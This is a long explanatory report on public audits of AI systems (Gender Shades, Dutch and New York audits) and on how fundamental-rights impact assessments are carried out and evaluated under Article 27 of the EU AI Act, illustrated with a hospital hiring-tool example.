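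The court makes recommendations to ministers and Parliament, who decide what to do about them. Two years later, many government systems still lacked basic checks. In October 2024 the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews, 2024) reported that agencies had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of these systems, and that only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (DutchNews, 2024) reported that the Dutch privacy regulator had warned a few months earlier that government agencies still widely used algorithms that discriminate.

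These later findings mostly concern other systems, so they do not show whether agencies fixed the six that failed. But they suggest that a prominent audit of nine algorithms had not led the rest of the government to assess its own.

New York offers a more direct example of a public auditor following up on its recommendations. In 2023 the State Comptroller recommended improvements in how the New York City government managed its own use of AI, which is separate from the hiring law. A follow-up in September 2026 found that the city had carried out only part of them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is a gain in transparency, but the longer list could reflect more complete reporting, more tools or both.

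### Gender Shades and its re-test

The clearest evidence that an audit changed AI products comes from Gender Shades, a 2017 test of face-analysis software. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had noticed that such software often worked badly on darker-skinned women. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Each product had to classify members of parliament as male or female from their photographs.

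The researchers needed no special access because they submitted photographs through the same interfaces that software developers used. They then compared error rates for women and men with lighter and darker skin. All three products erred most often on darker-skinned women.

In December 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies without naming any of them in the paper. This gave the companies time to respond before publication, much as security researchers warn a software company before disclosing a weakness. Buolamwini and Gebru published the names and results in February 2018, and *The New York Times* covered the story. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after receiving the findings, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about six months.

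In August 2018, researchers repeated the test on the new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, and published the comparison in 2019. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
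| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

The three named companies greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women without making their products worse overall. The two unnamed companies had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, which suggests that the improvement was not industry-wide. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which strengthens the case that the audit influenced them.

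But this was not a randomised test of public naming. The researchers chose the original companies partly for their market share, and those companies may have had more money or more reason to improve. No one tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products could have improved by just as much from a worse starting point. Kairos also responded publicly to the original audit, so the publicity had reached it too. A randomised test would have measured a larger group of companies, publicly named half of them at random, and measured them all again.

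The audit also combined several kinds of pressure. Companies received a specific account of the fault and a deadline, and they knew that journalists would compare them with competitors. Naming a company without telling it what was wrong might have achieved much less.

A good score in the re-test also doesn't prove that a product improved for everyone. The original paper described how to reproduce the set of photographs, so a company could have tuned its product to similar pictures. Error rates also depend on which results a company counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, compared with the 17.0% that the researchers measured, because it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. A hospital reading a company's accuracy figure should ask how many cases the company left out.

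Making a system better at one task may not make it better at another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on tasks that included judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Police use this kind of matching, and errors can lead them to the wrong person, but Gender Shades had not tested it.

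Larger changes followed in June 2020, during protests across the United States against police violence and racism. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell its technology to the police until a federal law regulated it. Campaigners and politicians had often cited Gender Shades by then, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the protests.

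### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What auditors examined | What became public | Who could act on it | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Summaries on employers' websites, with no central list | City agency, with fines | One employer avoided such tools for city jobs; effect on hiring unknown |
| Digital Services Act | Compliance with a platform's legal duties | Reports and company responses, without confidential parts | European Commission, with fines | Companies must answer recommendations; effect on users unclear |
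| Netherlands Court of Audit | Management, data, privacy and security of nine algorithms | Findings about named agencies | Ministers and Parliament | One algorithm withdrawn; repairs to the six that failed unclear |
| Gender Shades | Error rates on one task | Company names and error rates | Nobody with legal powers | Errors on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points |

Gender Shades had no legal enforcement behind it, yet it has the best evidence of change, partly because it studied something easy to measure twice. Researchers can count misclassified photographs before and after an update. Clearer responsibility for a Dutch government algorithm may be just as valuable, but it doesn't produce a single figure, so the weaker evidence for the broader audits doesn't mean they achieved nothing.

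Publicity seems to work best when the audited company cannot control it. Microsoft could not withdraw the Gender Shades results, but an employer in New York can decide that the law does not cover its tool or take down an embarrassing report. It also matters whether the people reading the audit are customers. A software developer who read about IBM's error rate could buy from a competitor, but a nurse who finds a low impact ratio on a hospital's website can only apply for a job elsewhere, perhaps at a hospital with the same tool.

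Legal powers could make up for this if the authority knows which systems exist and checks the reports itself. The Comptroller's review suggests that checking the reports matters a great deal, since the city had them and still missed most of the potential problems.

The EU AI Act avoids some of New York's difficulty by classifying a system mainly by its intended purpose rather than by how much weight an employer gives it. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool cannot escape the rules by saying that recruiters also read the CVs, and it has to register the tool in an EU database. But the Act does not require the company to publish impact ratios or error rates. Researchers who wanted to repeat the Gender Shades method on hiring tools could use the database to find products to test, but would still need a way to submit CVs to them.

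## How is a fundamental-rights impact assessment carried out?

A deployer carries out a fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) by describing how it will use an AI system, working out whose rights the system could harm and how badly, and deciding what to do about those risks. Article 27 of the AI Act lists what the assessment must contain but does not prescribe a method. Several organisations have proposed methods, and in November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to submit.

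### Who must do one, and when?

The duty to carry out an assessment covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic, even when a public body runs them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, notes that the duty on financial firms also excludes fraud detection.

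Whether a private organisation needs an FRIA as a provider of public services depends on what the organisation does, not on what it uses the system for. A private clinic that treats patients under a public contract would therefore probably need an FRIA for its hiring tool, even though hiring is not a public service.

The deployer must complete the FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or an assessment the provider has already done. If the hospital opened a second site and used the same ranking tool there for the same kinds of job, it could probably reuse its first FRIA. The Act doesn't define "similar", but the two cases would hardly be similar if the new site recruited most of its nurses abroad. The deployer needs to take particular care with a provider's assessment, because the provider wants to sell the tool.

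Article 27, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, requires an update if the deployer considers that any element of the assessment has changed or gone out of date. The Act sets no regular review, so the timing depends on the deployer. The hospital, for example, would have to update its FRIA if it noticed that its recruiters had begun to read only the first twenty names. A fixed review date, plus a review after each new version of the tool, would make such changes less likely to be missed.

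### The six required elements

The table lists the six elements, with examples of what the hospital might write. The last column shows roughly how much a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would already cover.

| Element | Example from the hospital | Already in a DPIA? |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The tool ranks applicants for each vacancy, and recruiters choose whom to interview | Mostly |
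| How long and how often it will use the system | From March 2028, for about 200 vacancies a year | Partly |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Foreign-trained nurses, disabled applicants, people with career breaks | Only people whose data the hospital processes |
| The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's instructions | The tool scores unfamiliar diplomas too low | In principle, but often only data protection risks |
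| How people will oversee the system | A second recruiter reads a random sample of CVs from below thirtieth place | Partly |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Pause the ranking and reconsider the applicants affected | Mostly for data breaches |

A deployer could fill in all six elements without reaching any conclusion. Article 27 does not expressly ask it to rate the risks, consult anyone or decide whether to go ahead, and the sixth element concerns what happens after harm has occurred. But the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a deployer that lists possible harms without considering how likely or serious they are has arguably not assessed the risks.

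### Combining the FRIA with a DPIA

Under the original Act, a fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) "shall complement" any data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that already meets some of the FRIA duties. It was unclear whether a deployer had to write the overlapping parts twice. The European Parliament and Council settled this in July 2026 by allowing the deployer to refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include them in the FRIA. The Commission's template must also allow this.

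The new rule saves the hospital some work because its DPIA will already describe how it handles CVs, who can see them and when it deletes them. The two assessments can share one document. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, begins with a single description of the project, the data, the AI system and the parties involved, then checks whether each assessment is necessary.

But the shortcut applies only to duties that the DPIA has already met. This condition matters because, as Mantelero argues, DPIAs tend to squeeze other rights into data protection categories. In a DPIA, the hospital would check whether its data about a nurse's diploma are accurate. She does hold that diploma, so the data could be accurate, but the tool could still score it too low.

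A DPIA also focuses on people whose data an organisation processes. An applicant who gives up on the online form may leave almost no data, and patients on a ward that stays short of nurses do not appear in the recruitment records. A hospital that copied its list of affected people from the DPIA would miss both groups.

### Notification and fines

After completing the FRIA, the deployer must send the results and the completed template to the market surveillance authority. This doesn't apply to systems that the authority has allowed onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. The hospital doesn't need approval or a reply before it starts using the tool. CECU describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements apart from this submission.

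Article 99(4) does not appear to set a fine for most deployers that breach Article 27, although commentators disagree about whether EU law sets one. Article 99(4) applies only to breaches of the provisions it lists. The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26, such as following the instructions for use, but omits Article 27. The 2026 amendment added certain duties under Article 25 to the list but did not add Article 27. agentliability-eu (2026), a compliance website, nevertheless cites Article 99(4) for a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 27.

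As an exception, the new Article 75c lets the AI Office impose fines at this level for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". That phrase also supports the view that a provision missing from the list does not normally carry the fine. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. The exception might therefore cover a model developer that ran a public job-placement service with a tool built on its own model, but it would not cover a hospital that buys its tool from another company.

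Other deployers can still face consequences for ignoring Article 27. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set penalties, which can include fines, warnings and other measures, for any breach of the Act. Each state also decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The hospital could therefore face a fine in one country and only a warning in another for the same failure.

### The Commission's draft template

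The draft template appeared on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It is a questionnaire that follows the order of the six elements. An accompanying draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers need an FRIA, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

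Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. Once the Commission adopts the final version, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission will also offer it as an automated online tool. None of the six elements is a decision, so a form that follows them closely may not prompt the hospital to record whether it should use the AI system. The hospital can still add its ratings and its decision.

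The AI Office also plans to test the draft template. It gave deployers until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, and participants will apply the template to one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, the AI Office will select a mixture of uses, organisations and member states.

These tests should reveal which questions are confusing or take too long. They will provide weaker evidence about whether the template helps deployers find risks, because a deployer cannot report a risk it has overlooked. The AI Office could ask a separate team to assess some of the same systems and compare the answers. Volunteers are also likely to take more care than deployers that regard the form as a nuisance.

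### Rating the risks, step by step

In January 2025, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) presented a method that goes well beyond the six elements. A working group led by Alessandro Mantelero had already applied it to four real cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that APDCAT released free software in October 2026 to guide users through the method. In May 2026, the Commission's research department published a note by Mantelero (2026), *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which describes a similar method for scientists who apply for EU funding. The note is advisory and is not official EU guidance.

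The assessor first describes the system and its use, much as Article 27 requires. For the hospital, the description should include the recruiters' habit of stopping at the thirtieth name.

The next step is to identify the people and rights that the use could affect. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights named in the AI Act and argues that AI can affect others too. The annex to Mantelero's note gives examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The hospital could go through the Charter and write down a reason for each right it leaves out. It would probably keep non-discrimination, the inclusion of disabled people, data protection and the right to an effective remedy, among others.

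For each right, the assessor then rates the potential harm as low, medium, high or very high on four measures: its probability, the share of the affected group it could reach, its gravity, and the difficulty of repairing it. Probability and reach determine the likelihood, and gravity and difficulty of repair determine the severity. Likelihood and severity then determine the overall risk to that right.

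This requires a rule for combining two levels into one. Suppose the hospital chooses the following grid before rating anything and uses it for all three combinations.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **High** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

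The hospital's first ratings might look like this.

| Right and possible harm | Probability and reach | Likelihood | Gravity and repair | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination: the tool scores foreign nursing diplomas too low | High, high | High | High, high | High | High |
| Inclusion of disabled people: applicants with screen readers cannot finish the form | Medium, medium | Medium | High, medium | Medium | Medium |
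| Data protection: an outsider obtains applicants' CVs | Low, very high | Medium | Medium, high | Medium | Medium |
| Effective remedy: applicants learn of a wrong score only after the hospital has filled the post | Very high, very high | Very high | Medium, high | Medium | High |

Each rating needs evidence. For the first row, the hospital could give the tool fifty pairs of CVs that differ only in the nursing diploma. If the CV with the foreign diploma scored lower in thirty pairs and higher in two, the hospital could easily defend a high probability rating. For the fourth row, the hospital only has to check when it currently sends rejections. It helps if two people rate each risk separately and then discuss any differences, because one may know something the other does not.

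The hospital then chooses measures and rates the risks again. A measure should change at least one of the four judgements, or there is little reason to list it.

| Right | Measure | What changes | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | A recruiter reads every foreign-trained nurse's CV, whatever its rank, before anyone sends invitations | Probability falls to low, difficulty of repair to medium | Medium |
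| Inclusion of disabled people | The hospital repairs the form and also accepts applications by email | Probability falls to low | Low |
| Data protection | The hospital deletes old CVs and stores each vacancy's files separately | Reach falls to medium | Low |
| Effective remedy | Applicants have a week to request a human review before interviews begin | Probability and reach fall to medium, difficulty of repair to low | Low |

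The final step is to decide whether to go ahead. If the tool's treatment of foreign diplomas amounts to unlawful indirect discrimination, the hospital may not use it in that way, even if the assessment gave it a medium rating and the rest turned out well. A cautious hospital might use the tool for cleaning and office jobs, but have recruiters read every nursing application until the software company has corrected the fault and the tool has passed a repeat of the paired test. The head of recruitment probably asked for the tool, so someone else should make this decision.

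### Levels or numbers?

The May 2026 note rates each right separately and does not combine the ratings into an overall score (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). This fits Mantelero's view that a benefit elsewhere cannot offset harm to a fundamental right. For example, strong protection of applicants' data does not make up for the tool ranking a nurse unfairly.

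Averaging the ratings would hide her problem. If low counts as 1 and medium as 2, the hospital's four remaining risks average 1.25, which is close to low, although the risk of discrimination is still medium. If the hospital added ten rights that the tool barely affects, each rated low, the average would fall to 1.07 with no improvement in the tool.

The choice of numbers can also change the result. For example, one system might pose a medium risk to each of four rights, while another poses a low risk to three rights and a very high risk to the fourth. If low, medium, high and very high count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first system has the worse average, 2 against 1.75. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the second is worse, 2.75 against 2. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either set.

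Multiplying likelihood by severity has a similar weakness. A trivial harm that is almost certain (4 × 1) and a devastating harm that is unlikely (1 × 4) both score 4, although most people would want the hospital to deal with them differently.

Numerical scores help a ministry with 200 AI systems decide which to examine first, because it can easily sort the systems by score. But it could also sort them by the highest risk to any single right, and then by how many rights have a risk at that level. This would put the system with one very high risk at the top without averaging anything.

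Levels are not objective either. In the hospital's grid, low and high combine to give medium. If that one cell gave low instead, the likelihood of discrimination after the measures would be low, and the hospital would report a low remaining risk to foreign-trained nurses rather than a medium one. The hospital should set the grid in advance and publish it with the results. It should also show measurements, such as impact ratios and error rates, next to the levels they support, so that readers can see what a rating of "high" is based on.

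### Who takes part?

Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to consult anyone. One of the Act's recitals suggests involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but a recital creates no duty.

The proposed methods give different weight to consultation. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding method called HUDERIA. HUDERIA covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and makes involving affected people a distinct part of the process. The Catalan software covers the system description, the choice of rights, the ratings and the measures in turn, with no separate consultation stage. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out an FRIA process designed around participation.

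CECU (2025) wants affected people to take part from the beginning and to have real influence over decisions. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, also asks for their meaningful involvement throughout, and wants assessments to consider harm to groups and society as well as to individuals.

Consultation is harder for the hospital than for a school or a housing association, because next year's applicants don't yet know they will apply. The hospital could instead invite a nurses' association, a disability organisation and some recently hired foreign-trained nurses, though the last group includes only applicants who got jobs. The hospital should hold these meetings before it rates the risks, because afterwards participants can only comment on a list someone else has written.

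### Who is qualified to do it?

In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero said there were very few experts in this kind of assessment and the most suitable person was an organisation's data protection officer. Data protection officers took part in the Catalan working group, and Mantelero found that they could carry out the assessments with the right training. The hospital must already have one, because EU law requires public bodies to appoint them.

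Having the data protection officer write the fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) is practical, but someone who has spent ten years on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) may look for data protection risks first, and the FRIA was supposed to look beyond those. The roles also conflict. Under EU law, the organisation carries out the DPIA and the data protection officer advises on it. An officer who wrote the FRIA, then advised on a DPIA that shared half its text, would partly be checking their own work.

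ENNHRI recommends that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. CECU also wants experts in the technology and in the field where the deployer will use it. The hospital could let its data protection officer coordinate, while a recruiter explains how the ranking works in practice, a nursing expert compares the diplomas, and an equality lawyer reviews the conclusions. A small clinic could not afford to hire all of these people for every system, but several clinics using the same tool could share them.

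### Can the assessment stop a project?

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out five phases and is mainly for public authorities. It says that an FRIA must inform the decision to deploy a system, not justify it afterwards. CECU similarly wants FRIAs to include the possibility of halting a deployment. HUDERIA includes an initial analysis of whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem.

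None of these methods can force an organisation to stop a project. The Catalan software calculates the remaining risk, but APDCAT leaves the organisation responsible for analysing the results. An FRIA can therefore stop a project only if the organisation has given someone the authority to stop it, or if a regulator intervenes.

EU data protection law has a stronger safeguard than Article 27. If a DPIA shows a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts, and the authority can prohibit it. Under Article 27, the hospital only has to notify the market surveillance authority, however high the risks are, and the Act sets no deadline for the authority to read the notification. Where the same risk appears in both assessments, the DPIA may therefore be what delays the project.

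Article 27 only requires the hospital to finish its FRIA before first use, which could be a year after it signed the contract. If the hospital did the assessment before buying, it could still choose another tool or make the purchase conditional on a corrected diploma list. If the software company would not share enough information before the sale, the contract could let the hospital withdraw over any risk that the FRIA later found and neither side could fix.

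### The case for and against a questionnaire

Many deployers will need a form with set questions. A small town council that buys one tool for benefit claims may employ nobody who has studied human rights law, and the questions would at least show it where to start. They also make it harder to leave out part of the assessment, and they let an authority compare hundreds of submissions, which could matter a good deal if authorities remain short of staff. FRA (2025) has called on the EU and its member states to give these authorities enough money, staff and technical support.

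The usual objection to forms is that people fill them in just to finish them. ECNL calls the temptation to reduce an FRIA to a simple checklist "inherently dangerous", and CECU wants the assessment to provoke debate. A hospital that uses hiring software could answer every question truthfully, copy the software company's description of its safeguards, and never ask a recruiter how far down the list of candidates they read.

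How much an assessment reveals depends heavily on its questions. MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* (2025) requires the deployer to state exactly how many times a day, week or month it will use the system. The hospital could give that figure and learn nothing about who might lose an interview. The questionnaire also asks what outputs the deployer expects and how it will use them in decisions. An honest answer would mention the thirtieth name, which is probably the most important fact in the assessment.

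Some evidence suggests that shorter assessment forms are better. Rijo reports that Politecnico di Torino, the university where Mantelero works, said the Catalan cases had shown how to streamline the procedure by avoiding long checklists. This is the developers' own conclusion from four cases, so it doesn't show that a short form would work as well for an organisation without their help.

Few of the critics are asking the Commission to abandon its template. ENNHRI wanted a public consultation on it, which is now under way, and separate guidance on how to apply it. Even the May 2026 note contains questionnaires, one for researchers and one for the people who review their proposals. The Commission could borrow the idea of a reviewers' questionnaire. If someone outside the project had to question the hospital's answers before it submitted them, that person could ask to see the evidence behind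 each rating and watch a recruiter work through a list.

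## How good are the assessments that organisations produce?

Most of the rights assessments that researchers have studied are narrow, and there is little evidence that they led anyone to change a system. Organisations usually consider data protection and sometimes discrimination, but often overlook the right most closely connected with what the system does. Most deployers covered by the AI Act's duty to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment do not have to complete one until December 2027, although police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places has required one since February 2025. The evidence below comes from interviews, voluntary trials and a worked example.

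### Which rights organisations consider

The broadest evidence comes from FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twelve were experts, such as academics, and 26 worked for organisations that developed or used potentially high-risk systems. None of these organisations assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks.

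| Area | Interviews | What providers and deployers considered | What they overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Discrimination, data protection, effective remedy | Right to liberty, for example if a system influences detention |
| Education | 6 | Discrimination, privacy | Right to education |
| Employment | 7 | Mainly discrimination | Right to work and to choose an occupation |
| Law enforcement | 6 | Little; one mentioned discrimination | Presumption of innocence, privacy |
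| Public benefits | 9 | Discrimination, privacy | Right to social security |

Some of these gaps are a matter of vocabulary. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, but one deployer realised that a reading test could underrate children who spoke another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let teachers register those children as second-language learners. An assessment should lead to this kind of action, even if the deployer doesn't name the right involved.

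In other cases, people missed the harm itself. A company developing software to recognise asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, then acknowledged that the results might influence the asylum decision. An expert explained that if the software got a dialect wrong, officials would assume the applicant was lying.

Finding a problem didn't always lead to action. One deployer of AI in employment measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new measures or policies. The deployer of a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending or violence said two audits had found no bias in the variables it used, but an expert told FRA that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk ratings. Both statements could be true if the audits looked only at recorded variables and Roma origin was not one of them.

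To reduce risks, organisations removed personal information from data, tested for bias, trained staff and, above all, relied on human oversight. One of the few more inventive measures was to let a system raise more false alarms and warn users about them, so that users would not trust it automatically. But FRA usually could not establish why an organisation had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. If the hospital wrote that recruiters make the final decision, it would be relying on the same kind of untested safeguard, since recruiters rarely read past the thirtieth name.

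FRA describes the study's findings as a partial picture. The interviews took place before the Act's rules on high-risk systems applied or the Commission had issued detailed guidance. Interviewees may also have forgotten to mention rights that their written assessments covered. But FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk, and if those who refused were less interested in rights, practice elsewhere could be worse.

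### The Dutch trials

In 2021 Utrecht University developed a more structured approach for the Dutch interior ministry, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). A mixed group of staff answers a set of legal, ethical and technical questions together. The group weighs an algorithm's expected benefits against its effects on rights, then discusses whether to change it or stop using it.

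*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes trials that the ministry later paid for. The university and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology team, guided 15 trials, mostly in 2023. Eight took place in municipalities, including two in The Hague. Other participants included the tax administration, the education inspectorate, two provinces and the Royal Marechaussee, a military police force. One trial was unfinished when the researchers reported.

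The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with half an hour beforehand to discuss the case and half an hour afterwards for feedback. Between 3 and 20 people attended each session, though the researchers recommend 4 to 8. With eight people, a session takes 40 hours of staff time, not counting preparation. Five hours was enough for many cases, but other groups ran out of time to examine issues such as data quality. Rijks ICT Gilde had warned participants that the trial would not produce a full, in-depth assessment.

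Participants liked the process, including some who had been sceptical. Lawyers, data scientists and managers learned how the others had made decisions about the algorithm, and one participant said the assessment had revealed problems that the organisation needed to act on. In some trials where the algorithm did not affect fundamental rights, staff still found ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible for it. However, Straatman and colleagues do not identify any algorithm that an organisation changed, paused or abandoned because of an assessment.

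The trials were not designed to measure such changes. The researchers collected feedback soon after the last session, and the university's team did not normally have access to the completed assessments. It therefore could not judge whether the answers were accurate, or check a year later whether anyone had carried out the promised actions. The researchers acknowledge that because the organisations had volunteered, the feedback may have been more favourable and very risky or controversial algorithms less likely to appear. The university was also evaluating a tool it had developed.

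The trials are good evidence that a mixed group of officials can usefully discuss an algorithm in an afternoon or two, but weak evidence that these discussions protect anyone.

### A worked example from lending

A third approach turns the assessment into a calculation. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues demonstrate one such method, FRIAct, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. They apply it to LoanLens, a fictitious bank credit-scoring system with a chatbot that explains the scores to staff. An employee of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped design the example, but it involves no real borrowers or loan decisions.

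The assessor first answers a questionnaire about matters such as data, transparency and human oversight. The answers give an average risk from 1 to 10, which the method converts to a percentage, *Q*. For each right, the assessor then rates the intensity of the possible harm, the effort needed to repair it, and its likelihood, also from 1 to 10. Severity is the average of intensity and repair effort. Before the system goes into use, the score for each right is:

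0.3 × *Q* + 0.7 × (severity × likelihood)

A system passes if it scores below 50. If it scores at least 50 but below 75, it needs further safeguards or monitoring, and at 75 or above the bank must not develop it as planned.

LoanLens had a *Q* of 31. The researchers rated the effect of a wrongful credit refusal on human dignity at 10 for intensity, the maximum, but only 2 for repair effort, so its severity was 6. They rated the likelihood at 1 because a staff member makes the final decision. The score was therefore 13.5, an easy pass. All nine rights they rated had the same repair effort and likelihood, and none scored above 13.5.

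LoanLens would still have passed if its likelihood rating had been 9, which the method describes as "almost certain", because its score would have been 47.1. Only a rating of 10 would have taken the score over the threshold, to 51.3. A bank could therefore be almost sure that its system would violate applicants' dignity as severely as the scale allows, and still not have to add a safeguard. Cosentini and colleagues call their weights arbitrary and open to refinement, and this result suggests that the thresholds need refining too.

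The low likelihood rating is also hard to justify. The bank may use the credit-scoring model once it is 80% accurate, so up to one decision in five could be wrong. A likelihood of 1 means harm would occur only in exceptional conditions, which assumes staff catch nearly every mistake. Nobody tested that assumption, and people often trust a computer's score too readily.

The choice of rights is also odd. The nine include the right to marry, on the reasoning that people may need a loan to start a family. They omit privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, even though the researchers had identified women, foreigners and disabled people as groups the system might treat unfairly. The questionnaire covers data and fairness in general terms but does not score these rights separately. FRA's interviewees tended to make the opposite mistake, focusing on privacy,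 data protection and non-discrimination and overlooking other rights.

### Recurring weaknesses and attempted remedies

An organisation that treats rights as only a matter of data protection may never start an assessment. One of FRA's interviewees thought a system could not be high-risk because it processed no personal data. For the same reason, according to one expert, a police force did not assess software for detecting false crime reports, although another expert believed that the software did use personal data. Even without personal data, the software could lead officers to disbelieve a genuine victim.

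One remedy is to work through a list of rights. An organisation that helps others assess their systems told FRA that it asks about 50 rights, after using a description of the system to rule out irrelevant ones. It considers this quick and efficient, but nobody has compared its results with those of an ordinary assessment. A list alone may not be enough. In some Dutch trials, facilitators prepared the section on rights in advance to make sure the group identified the correct ones. A hospital without a facilitator would have to find that expertise elsewhere.

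Late assessment is another common weakness. Almost all the organisations in the Dutch trials chose an algorithm they had already developed or put into use, so the discussion often revisited decisions the developers had made months before. In the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), an interview with two of the researchers, Julia Straatman recommends Rotterdam's approach. The city does a short preliminary check of every algorithm it has or plans to develop, then decides whether a full assessment is necessary. The interview gives no figures on how many checks led to a full assessment or a change of plan.

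One outside developer in the trials complained that when an assessment starts early, too many details are still unclear to answer the questions properly. The hospital could answer what it can before it buys the ranking tool, list the questions it can't yet answer, and return to them before first use.

The provider will have some of the missing answers. The Dutch organisations invited the outside developers to the sessions, and said afterwards that they understood their algorithms better. The developers also found the sessions instructive, but several said that they would have to charge for their time. This is probably the easiest remedy for the hospital to copy, by writing a fixed number of hours into the contract. However, the only evidence for it is participants' opinions, and ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* lists relying only on a provider's assurances as a sign of a weak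 FRIA. The hospital should therefore ask the company's engineer for test results as well as explanations.

The provider may also lack the information needed for an assessment. One company that made a system for asylum interviews could not check whether the system flagged some groups more often than others, because its developers had no access to data from actual use. In such cases the deployer has to do the check.

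The people a system affects are rarely present when it is assessed. The Dutch researchers list about 50 roles that attended the trials, from data engineer to contract manager, and only one is "citizen". Some organisations had asked what a citizens' panel would add. In FRA's own discussions with 18 members of the public, parents pointed out that a reading test might misjudge a child who stutters or speaks a regional dialect, and a participant in Spain asked how people could complain about a police system if they didn't know it existed. These discussions show that outsiders can raise relevant risks, but they were separate from any organisation's assessment, so they don't show that deployers would act on those risks.

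Finally, many assessments have no clear connection to a decision. Some organisations began the Dutch trials without deciding who would receive the result or what it was for. Straatman said that a FRAIA often remains a one-off exercise. In Rotterdam, a named person must sign off the results and is accountable for them, which makes the assessment harder to forget. It is unclear whether that person can also stop a project, and neither Straatman nor her colleagues report an evaluation of the arrangement.

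FRIAct is meant to solve the same problem with automatic stops. Certain answers to its questionnaire, such as that staff cannot override the system's decisions, halt the assessment until someone changes the system. These stops are harder to ignore than advice, but the LoanLens example never triggered one. They also depend on honest answers from people who may want the project to continue. The Dutch researchers recommend a facilitator with no stake in the algorithm, and Straatman advises against using the project's manager.

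### What equality bodies can check

Equality bodies and human rights institutions will be able to check some assessments, because Article 77 of the AI Act gives them the right to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. According to FRA's account of the original article, they can also ask this authority to organise technical tests of a system in certain situations.

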